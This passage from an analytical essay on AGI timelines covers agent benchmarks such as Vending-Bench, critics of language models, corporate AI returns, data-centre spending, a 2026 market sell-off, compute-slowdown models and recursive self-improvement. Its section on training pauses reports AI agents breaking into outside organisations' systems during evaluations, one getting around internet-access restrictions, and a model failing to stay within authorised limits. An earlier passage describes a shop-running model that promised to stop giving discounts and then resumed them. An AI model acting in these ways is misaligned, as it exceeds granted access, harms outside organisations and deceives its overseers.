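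Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who took it. But in its worst run it finished with $476, less than it started with. Agents misread delivery dates or forgot orders and then rarely recovered. Andon Labs found no clear connection between these failures and when the context window filled up, so a longer memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

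Newer models do much better. In a later version that simulates a full year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, up from about $5,000 for Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

In spring 2025, Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost roughly a fifth of its money. Employees talked the model into discounts. When one of them questioned this, it said it would stop but started again within days. A human manager who did that would seem unable to learn. In a second phase, newer models with better software and stricter procedures mostly made a profit, although journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded a version in their newsroom to give away much of its stock, including a games console. Because both the models and the procedures had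 changed, the results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement, but they do show that a shop can become profitable before anyone solves continual learning.

### The case that something basic is missing

Yann LeCun still denies that language models are intelligent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He judges intelligence by how someone solves new problems without prior training, not by accumulated knowledge. He made the same point in Seoul in October 2026, when he talked about teenagers who learn to drive in a few hours, so this year's results haven't changed his mind.

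One of his older arguments has held up badly. In talks in 2023 he said that if each token has a small chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 10,000 tokens, that probability is about 0.005 percent. Yet reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens and reach the right answer. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but reinforcement learning has taught models to correct themselves.

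His claim about new problems is harder to dismiss. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against it, but those games have fixed rules. A perfect score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI wouldn't settle it either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition measures coverage of many domains and doesn't require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions.

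Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models mostly learn to imitate what people wrote. He thinks an agent should instead pursue goals and learn from the results of its own actions. He also believes the world is far more complex than any model or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations for as long as it acts. For the same reason, he considers synthetic data "a big mistake".

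According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. That sounds milder than "a dead end", the phrase in the headline of his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, but he remains a critic of them. He and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Their goal is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as the human brain uses. If forgetting is as curable as Sutton believes, better models could arrive fairly soon, despite his criticism of current ones.

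François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this standard, a model that needs millions of examples to learn something isn't very intelligent, however well it performs afterwards. Chollet wants to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that explain a few examples. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats his 2024 remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", which predates current models. In December 2024, Chollet accepted that OpenAI's o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models couldn't, though he didn't consider it AGI.

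Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main weakness is generalisation. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared current models to a student who becomes superb at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but probably has a worse career than a student who does well after only 100 hours. He said the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He wouldn't explain his own ideas for a solution, so outsiders can't judge how close he is. The interview also took place before the results of 2026.

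All four have helped found organisations that pursue their own diagnoses, just as Hassabis works for a company that has invested heavily in language models. Their remedies differ, but their complaints overlap a good deal. LeCun's teenager, Chollet's efficient learner and Sutskever's second student all learn a lot from little experience. Hassabis doesn't list this ability by name, and continual learning wouldn't necessarily provide it.

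### Scott Alexander's reply

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI isn't necessarily far off, even if critics are right that language models can never become AGI and researchers need a new paradigm.

AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and it will probably use deep learning. LeCun himself works within deep learning. The new paradigm that critics want would therefore be an advance about as large as the transformer or, at most, deep learning itself.

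To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The chance that it ends within t years is

t / (T + t)

Sevilla and Erdil give the same formula for an event that hasn't happened yet. The chance reaches 25 percent when the additional wait is a third of the time already passed. Nine years have passed since the transformer and, by Alexander's dating, 16 since modern deep learning, which gives his figures of about three and five years. He concludes that even someone who expects a new paradigm should give it a 25 percent chance of arriving about as soon as many believers in language models expect AGI.

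The arithmetic is correct, but the same formula also gives long waits a substantial chance:

| Start of the clock | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Catastrophic forgetting described (1989) | 37 | 12 years | 37 years | 111 years |

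The last row, which isn't Alexander's, counts from when researchers identified a problem they still haven't solved at the scale of a frontier model. Its median wait is four times as long as the transformer's. The formula also estimates the wait for any advance of a given size, not for a particular one. A revolutionary method for generating video could count as an advance of the transformer's size without helping a model learn on the job. Alexander has shown that the critics can't assume a long wait, but not that a short one is likely.

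He gives reasons to expect a shorter delay than the formula suggests. The number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast, and AI itself may help them. He also says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and laboratories now have the computers for that. A shorter delay is plausible if the new method runs well on the same chips and data, but less plausible if it requires an agent to learn from its own actions in the real world, because those actions take time however many chips a company owns.

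Alexander argues that laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" in which laboratories try out proposals they already have, before progress resumes from the same point. On this view, the lack of a new paradigm today is weak evidence that one is hard to find.

The months of confusion could easily turn into years. The transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments and grew with compute, so a laboratory might have to scale up several proposals before it recognised the right one. Meanwhile, investors would have just learned that the old method no longer worked. If they cut budgets, the search for a replacement would start with less money. Alexander's argument holds only if funding lasts through the gap between two paradigms, which is when a slump would be most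 likely to begin.

### Can language models become continual learners?

Some readers of Astral Codex Ten replied with AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that a system trained to imitate can't become a true continual learner just by reading more in its context window. Byrnes also believes, though he doesn't claim to have shown it, that further training can't turn a language model into one.

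One reader answered that laboratories already go well beyond imitation, because reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters in response to its own attempts, and this learning stops only when the developer freezes the model for release. The reader suspects that the main obstacle is economic. If a company's copy of a model learned on the job, the company would have to start over whenever the developer released a better model, which happens every few months. If so, continual learning may arrive without any new discovery, once releases slow down enough to make it worthwhile.

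Another reader pointed out that a system that learns continually might still be useless. If it needed 100 times as much practice as a person, someone would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five to ten, and nobody would train an office assistant that way. A laboratory could therefore solve continual learning and still have to solve efficient learning before its system could replace an employee.

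### From a list to a count

There may be fewer missing breakthroughs than items on Hassabis's list, because one advance could resolve three or four of them. A model that learned efficiently from its own mistakes would have a better memory, and it might also become more consistent and better at long projects. World models could similarly help with planning, visual reasoning and robotics. Existing methods could also gradually reduce the remaining inconsistencies without a breakthrough.

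Hendrycks and colleagues warn that workarounds hide weaknesses, and closing one gap can expose another. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, thinks he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. But he now finds that they can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

The arrival model can show how much this uncertainty matters. Hassabis's even odds can be read as a 50 percent chance that no further breakthrough is necessary, a 25 percent chance that one is and a 25 percent chance that two are. Under these assumptions, and at the same illustrative rate of one useful breakthrough every three years, the chance of having everything necessary within five years is 83 percent. It falls to 58 percent if there is also a 50 percent chance that closing the known gaps reveals two more gaps, each of which needs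 its own breakthrough.

Most of the remaining chance comes from the possibility that existing methods are enough. If at least one breakthrough is certain to be needed, and the chance of two hidden gaps stays the same, the figure drops to 41 percent. A forecaster therefore learns more by testing whether larger models are closing these gaps than by arguing over whether the list contains one breakthrough or two. Vending-Bench is useful for this because the test can be repeated a year later with the same tools and notes. If profits keep rising towards what a good strategy would earn and the bad runs disappear, the case for needing a new paradigm gets weaker. If average profits rise but every model still has runs in which it forgets an order and never recovers, the critics' case is stronger than the averages suggest.

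## Business results, investment and what could slow research

AI research would slump only if results were disappointing, investors pulled out their money, and research couldn't continue without it. By December 2026 results were disappointing in one sense, because most companies couldn't find AI's effect in their profits, but they kept buying more of it. AI companies' share prices had fallen sharply, but spending on data centres was still rising. If that spending levelled off, AI would probably keep improving at a quarter to just over half its recent pace.

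### The "95 percent" report

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's Project NANDA, is the most widely quoted evidence of disappointment. It reported that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return on generative AI. The researchers reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

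The figure covers software for specific tasks. About 60 percent of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had put one into use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. The other 95 percent therefore includes the 40 percent that had never looked into one. Among the organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded, which isn't obviously bad for new corporate software. About 40 percent had deployed a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, but these don't count towards the 5 percent.

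The sample was also small, and people at industry conferences aren't typical managers. The researchers relied on interviews rather than company accounts, and looked for results only about six months after a pilot. Project NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it may benefit if companies decide ordinary AI tools are inadequate.

The interviewees' complaints are more informative than the percentage. They said that AI tools didn't retain feedback or adapt to the way their company worked, which resembles the lack of continual learning on Hassabis's list. Although managers were disappointed with their official projects, employees at about 90 percent of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for work. Only 40 percent of companies had bought subscriptions.

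### Surveys of companies

McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveys far more people. Its online questionnaire in May and June 2026 received 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The 2026 figures below come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), and the 39 percent figure comes from McKinsey's previous report (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). "Scaling" means using AI beyond the pilot stage.

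| Share of respondents who report | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling AI agents, at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | 27% | 40% |
| Scaling AI agents, at smaller organisations | 22% | 22% |
| Scaling AI across the whole organisation | 38% | 44% |
| Any contribution from AI to operating profit | 39% | 37% |
| A significant contribution, at least 5 percent of operating profit | About 6% | About 6% |

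The fall from 39 to 37 percent means little, since even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Strikingly, though, the share didn't rise while many more large companies were scaling agents. A yes-or-no question can't show whether a company's gain grew from 1 to 3 percent of profit. But if such growth were common, more companies should have passed 5 percent, and they didn't.

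At the same time, 80 percent of respondents who use AI at work told McKinsey that it had made them more productive. They may be overestimating the benefit, and 44 percent of those who answered were top executives. Even if they are right, the effect on profit could be too small to notice. Suppose AI saves office staff two hours in a 40-hour week and their wages make up a fifth of the company's costs. The time saved is worth 1 percent of costs, but the company gains that only if it sells more or pays for fewer hours. The price of the AI also reduces the gain.

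About 20 percent of respondents said that operating costs had limited their use of AI, although most planned to invest more. The share of companies that predicted staff reductions in 2025 was about twice the share that reported them a year later.

Gartner found that 22 percent of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. Roughly 11 percent didn't know what their own department spent on AI in 2025, so they couldn't have calculated a return. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and poor risk controls, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. Even if that forecast is right, most of the projects would continue.

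### AI use and software output

Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's survey said that their organisations use AI. The US Census Bureau asks a much broader range of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The two surveys differ partly because the Census Bureau counts every small restaurant and repair shop with employees as one business.

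The drop in AI use that the Census Bureau recorded among large firms in mid-2025 was not the start of a general retreat. The share of firms with more than 250 employees using AI fell from about 14 percent in June to 12 percent in August, and some commentators suspected that a slump had begun. The bureau broadened its question later that year, so the earlier and later figures are not directly comparable, but the newer series shows use growing.

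Researchers can measure output more directly in software, where every change leaves a record. Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third company gave randomly chosen developers an AI coding assistant. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks.

A later study suggests that much of this extra work doesn't reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The gain can shrink because people still have to choose features, test them and approve the result. For example, if writing code is 30 percent of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the release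 still takes 81 percent as long as before (0.7 + 0.3/2.8), so output rises by only 24 percent. Customers also have limited time for new software.

### The productivity J-curve

Low returns may be temporary. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that a valuable technology can make companies look less productive at first. A company that adopts AI has to train its staff, organise its data and redesign its procedures. Accountants record the cost of this work at once but mostly don't count the result as an asset. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, tracing a J-shaped curve.

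Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend two years reorganising the work around AI. Annual output falls from 10,000 units to 9,000. Then the ten return to their old jobs, and the new procedures let everyone produce 15 percent more, so annual output reaches 11,500. The company recovers its 2,000 lost units in 16 months. An analyst who measured the return during the reorganisation would call the project a failure, while one who compared the third year with the second would see growth of 28 percent and overestimate the benefit.

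Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in official statistics when such hidden investments in computers and software are included. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar dip among manufacturers that adopted AI, followed by stronger growth at earlier adopters. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote that study, which mostly concerns AI from before ChatGPT.

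Supporters of the J-curve can use it to excuse any bad result unless they specify when the upturn should come. Researchers can test its prediction that early adopters should pull ahead of similar companies that start later. If companies that reorganised around generative AI in 2024 earn no more from it in 2028 than those that started in 2027, the theory fails for this technology. The J-curve also can't explain low returns at a company that bought chatbots and reorganised nothing, because that company has no hidden asset that could raise returns later.

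McKinsey's most successful respondents did redesign their procedures, as the theory predicts, but profitable companies can also afford more reorganisation. The flat profit figures are as consistent with a disappointing technology as with an early stage of the J-curve. If profits stayed flat for another two or three years, with most large companies past the pilot stage, the J-curve would be much harder to defend.

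### Revenue

Companies that can't find a profit from AI are nevertheless paying a lot for it. Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) gives these figures:

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | $13.44 |
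| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | $7.72 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $1.76 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | $0.04 |

Companies' half-year figures are normally unaudited, so the last row is less certain than the others. The net loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors can convert into shares, and those notes rose in value as the company did. The charge involved no cash, and the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion.

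Anthropic also reported adjusted profit margins, which exclude costs such as employees' shares, of −13 percent in the first quarter, 19 percent in the second and about 10 percent for the two combined. Those margins imply revenue of roughly $4.6 billion in the first quarter and $11.7 billion in the second. Disillusioned customers wouldn't more than double their spending in three months. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

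OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less reliable. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue had reached an annual rate of nearly $70 billion. Reports a month earlier had put the rate at just over $40 billion. An annual rate scales up revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year, so it isn't actual yearly revenue. In 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to use up $115 billion in cash through 2029, a forecast made before most of this growth. Anthropic also expects its losses to continue as it invests more.

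Some AI revenue is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) has warned about mutual commitments and shared ownership among AI companies and their suppliers. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a start-up, and the start-up spends the money on the chip maker's chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has bought anything.

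### Capital spending and debt

The largest risk to the current boom is the cost of data centres. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to calculations from company filings in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). This was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash.

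Growing cloud revenue gives these companies a reason to build. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) reports that over the year to the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 103 percent at Google's cloud business, 48 percent at Microsoft's and 39 percent at Amazon's. But Amazon's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus capital spending, was −$42.4 billion over twelve months, and the company plans to spend significantly more in 2027 than this year's $220 billion.

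Credit-rating agencies expect the gap to last. S&P Global Ratings forecast in August that six companies, including SpaceX, would together spend more than $1.3 trillion on capital investment in 2027, and that their combined free cash flow wouldn't recover until 2029, according to Jiemian News' *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). Moody's, whose group includes the data-centre company CoreWeave instead of SpaceX, estimates capital spending of over $800 billion in 2026 and possibly more than $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks most of these companies can take on more debt, but that higher borrowing costs could eventually restrain their spending, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026).

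The five largest companies also had about $2.8 trillion in commitments that Moody's mostly doesn't count as debt, including around $1 trillion in data-centre leases that hadn't yet begun. Such contracts will keep construction going for a while even if executives lose confidence. They would also make a later fall in revenue more damaging, because the companies would still owe the rent.

### The sell-off of November 2026

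Investors became much more nervous in the autumn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index reached a record on 6 October but had fallen more than 10 percent by early November, after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Anthropic raised $91 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November. The Nasdaq fell more than 5 percent the next day.

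On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was briefly 20 percent below its October record. Anthropic's shares traded 11 percent below their initial price, and chip makers' shares had fallen more than 43 percent since June, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Prices partly recovered by 1 December, but Hindustan Times' *Nasdaq-100 futures fall as Nvidia, Marvell and Intel shares slide* describes renewed selling the next day. On 4 December the Nasdaq Composite fell almost 2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

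Disappointment with AI systems explains little of the sell-off. Interest rates and inflation were rising, voters had turned against data centres, and Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a personal scandal before the board reinstated him. Nvidia's shares fell 23 percent in a week even though the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) interprets the sell-off as a reaction to how companies finance AI, not to the technology. That seems broadly right, although investors would worry less about the debt if they were sure of eventual profits.

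A lower share price matters when a company wants to sell more shares, and it may affect how much lenders will lend, but it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. A bad month on the stock market won't stop Anthropic's research. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before its share sale, and had spent $8.9 billion on computing in six months. Even if that spending tripled every year and the company had no revenue, its June reserves would pay for more than a year and a half of computing.

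Companies that depend on borrowing are in more danger. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031, which indicates what it would have to pay for new loans, had reached almost 18 percent. At that rate, borrowing $10 billion would cost $1.8 billion a year in interest. Gartner assumed a 12 percent return when it calculated how much revenue data centres need. A company that borrowed at 18 percent to build a data centre would lose money even if it earned that return.

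Surveys of investors and customers suggest different outlooks for AI spending. In Bank of America's November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the largest data-centre builders to announce a spending cut within six months. PYMNTS asked 180 senior technology executives at large American companies about their AI budgets, and none planned a cut. However, PYMNTS surveyed them between May and July, before the sell-off. The executives also buy AI services, while the fund managers help finance the data centres.

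In one early sign of restraint, Microsoft trimmed its spending forecast in October, while Alphabet told investors to expect another significant increase in 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Among the largest builders, only Microsoft's share price rose after the October results. If investors keep rewarding companies that spend less, others may follow. So far, raising money has become more expensive for AI companies, but investors haven't pulled out on the scale of an AI winter.

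### Todd's argument that the next few years are decisive

Benjamin Todd, who estimated the longer time horizons of current models, argued in 2025 that AI will either reach something like AGI by about 2030 or start to improve much more slowly. At the time, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing more than fourfold a year, and better methods were making each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. Together, they increased "effective compute" roughly 12-fold a year. Both kinds of growth depend on inputs that can't keep multiplying.

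Compute requires money, electricity and chips. Todd thought TSMC, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips, could make five times as many by diverting capacity from products such as phones, but that making 50 times as many would be a huge challenge. Better methods require researchers and experiments. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 300,000, and its rivals want to hire the same people.

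Todd expected these limits to take effect between about 2028 and 2032. By then, AI systems might earn enough to pay for the next increase in compute, or do enough research themselves to replace the missing staff. If they could do neither, progress would slow. He considered the two outcomes about equally likely, but said his probability varied between 30 and 80 percent depending on the day.

Recent spending supports his point about inputs. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are spending about $730 billion on capital projects in 2026, roughly three times as much as two years ago. If their spending kept tripling every two years, it would reach $6.6 trillion in 2030 and nearly $20 trillion in 2032, about a sixth of what the world produces today. Growth will have to slow well before then. Physical shortages may come sooner. Moody's found that buyers had already reserved nearly all AI memory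 chips for 2027 and 2028, and that new data centres in some European cities may wait ten years for a grid connection.

Revenue has grown faster than Todd assumed, which makes larger training runs easier to afford. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) concludes that demand is no longer in doubt, but that it is unclear whether companies can borrow, build and find enough power to meet it. This makes limits on supply and credit, rather than disappointed customers, the most likely cause of a slowdown now.

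Todd acknowledges that his two outcomes aren't strict alternatives. Progress could slow in 2030 and still lead to AGI in 2036. His argument also depends on what AGI requires. If a few more years of growth in compute are enough, the timing of the limits on that growth is crucial. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, more compute helps mainly by allowing more experiments, and the idea could arrive after spending has levelled off.

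### How much a funding slump would slow progress

AI laboratories use a large part of their compute for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and development, mostly experiments and models it never released. A cut in compute spending would mean fewer experiments as well as smaller final training runs.

To see how much difference this would make, suppose that compute now grows fivefold a year and better methods contribute a factor of three, for a combined factor of 15. Then compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, slightly more than better chips would probably provide if budgets stopped growing. Logarithms give a fair comparison, because capability tends to rise by similar amounts each time effective compute multiplies. If methods improve as fast as before, the share of the old yearly gain that remains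 is

log(1.5 × 3) / log(5 × 3) = 0.56

Algorithmic progress would probably slow as well, since researchers would run fewer experiments and some methods show their full advantage only at large scale. Halving it in logarithmic terms reduces the yearly factor from 3 to √3, or 1.73:

| | Compute growth per year | Gain from better methods per year | Share of the old yearly gain | Time to match one year of old progress |
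|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 5x | 3x | 100% | 1 year |
| Only compute slows | 1.5x | 3x | 56% | 1.8 years |
| Both slow | 1.5x | 1.73x | 35% | 2.8 years |
| Compute stops growing, methods slow | 1x | 1.73x | 20% | 4.9 years |

Progress continues in all of these cases. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, its growth would slow from the recent 14 points a year to about 8 in the second row and 5 in the third. An improvement as large as the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which took 13 months, would then take 2 to 3.5 years. People could easily mistake that for a plateau, as many did when GPT-5 came out.

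Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a more formal model. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and that efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute. Once research has adjusted to the new rate of compute growth, their equations reduce to

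growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, λ how much additional experimental compute speeds up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. All three are constants, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves. This rule implies a larger slowdown than the table's middle rows. If compute growth falls from fivefold to 1.5-fold, progress continues at 25 percent of its old rate (log 1.5 / log 5), because algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

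Whitfill and colleagues combined this rule with OpenAI's own spending projections, which implied slower growth from about 2028. AI would then reach 50 percent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80 percent reliability seven years later than the old trend suggested. The second delay is longer because more of the progress toward 80 percent reliability would happen after growth slows.

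Whitfill and colleagues tested their model by comparing language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both, although the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this evidence decisive. They also assume that compute, not researchers, limits progress, so their model can't account for AI systems that speed up research without more chips. Their forecast dates are already outdated, because time horizons have been growing faster than the seven-month doubling they used. Much of that acceleration came after reasoning models arrived, which suggests that a new method can change the pace of progress without a matching change in compute growth.

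A financial crash could also make compute cheaper for a while. Croucher points to the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when many builders went bankrupt but later companies used their networks. A laboratory with plenty of cash could similarly rent chips from a failed data-centre company at a discount. The leftover chips would help less than the leftover networks did, because AI chips become obsolete within several years, while fibre-optic cables last for decades.

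### Training pauses for safety

In 2026 several laboratories slowed their own research even though they had money to continue. In July a group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks.

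OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. This time the pause covered all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

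These delays aren't evidence that AI is heading for a long slump. The companies paused because their systems had become too capable to control safely, not because the results were disappointing. A short pause also sets progress back very little. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

Safety concerns could still affect funding. AI shares fell around the world when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development and other industry leaders agreed. Chip makers' shares recovered within about a week. A mandatory pause lasting years could delay AGI as much as an AI winter would, even if investors were still eager to fund the research.

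## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In 2026 the main argument for expecting breakthroughs to come faster was that AI systems had begun to do much of the research themselves. If better AI speeds up the work that produces still better AI, the past rate of progress is a poor guide to the next few years. AI has clearly made programming faster at the leading laboratories and has probably sped up their overall progress. But the most detailed public estimate is that the effect isn't yet strong enough to keep growing by itself, and there is less evidence that AI can come up with the new ideas that AGI may require.

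### The feedback loop

AI systems do some of the research that yields better methods, and those methods produce a more capable system from the same compute. That system then does more of the research, or does it better. People usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) points out that some use the term for any such feedback and others use it only for progress without human help. A more precise question is whether the loop could keep accelerating progress if a laboratory stopped adding researchers and chips.

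The answer depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. They can take more and more work while progress still speeds up, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains, provided that the capacity to do the work grows faster than the difficulty. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as a condition. In simplified form, the acceleration sustains itself if

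r × e × c > 1

- r is the return to research, the percentage by which AI methods become more efficient for each 1 percent increase in research effort. The harder new ideas are to find, the smaller r is.
- e is the fraction by which research effort increases when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Effort includes human researchers, AI agents and the chips used for experiments.
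- c is the number of ECI points gained when methods become 2.72 times as efficient, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5 from the relationship between compute and ECI scores. The condition therefore holds if e is above about 15 percent (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the ECI than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

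The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which makes the product of the three terms 0.56.

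At that strength, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before. Suppose someone discovers a method that makes training twice as efficient. The better AI then helps researchers raise efficiency by another 48 percent, and the next two rounds add 25 percent and 13 percent. By the time the gains fade out, training is almost five times as efficient as it was before the discovery. If each ECI point made research 20 percent more productive instead of 9, every round would be larger than the one before.

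Two of the inputs are very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high. Changing these two numbers in their formula gives the following results for r × e × c, if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | If AI doubled productivity | If AI quadrupled productivity |
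|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Threefold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most optimistic combination exceeds 1. Even that value may be too high, because research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

But e is probably rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate how much the next point will help. Two of the economists who made the estimate call it "very loose" in their note for METR, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

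### The laboratories' own measurements

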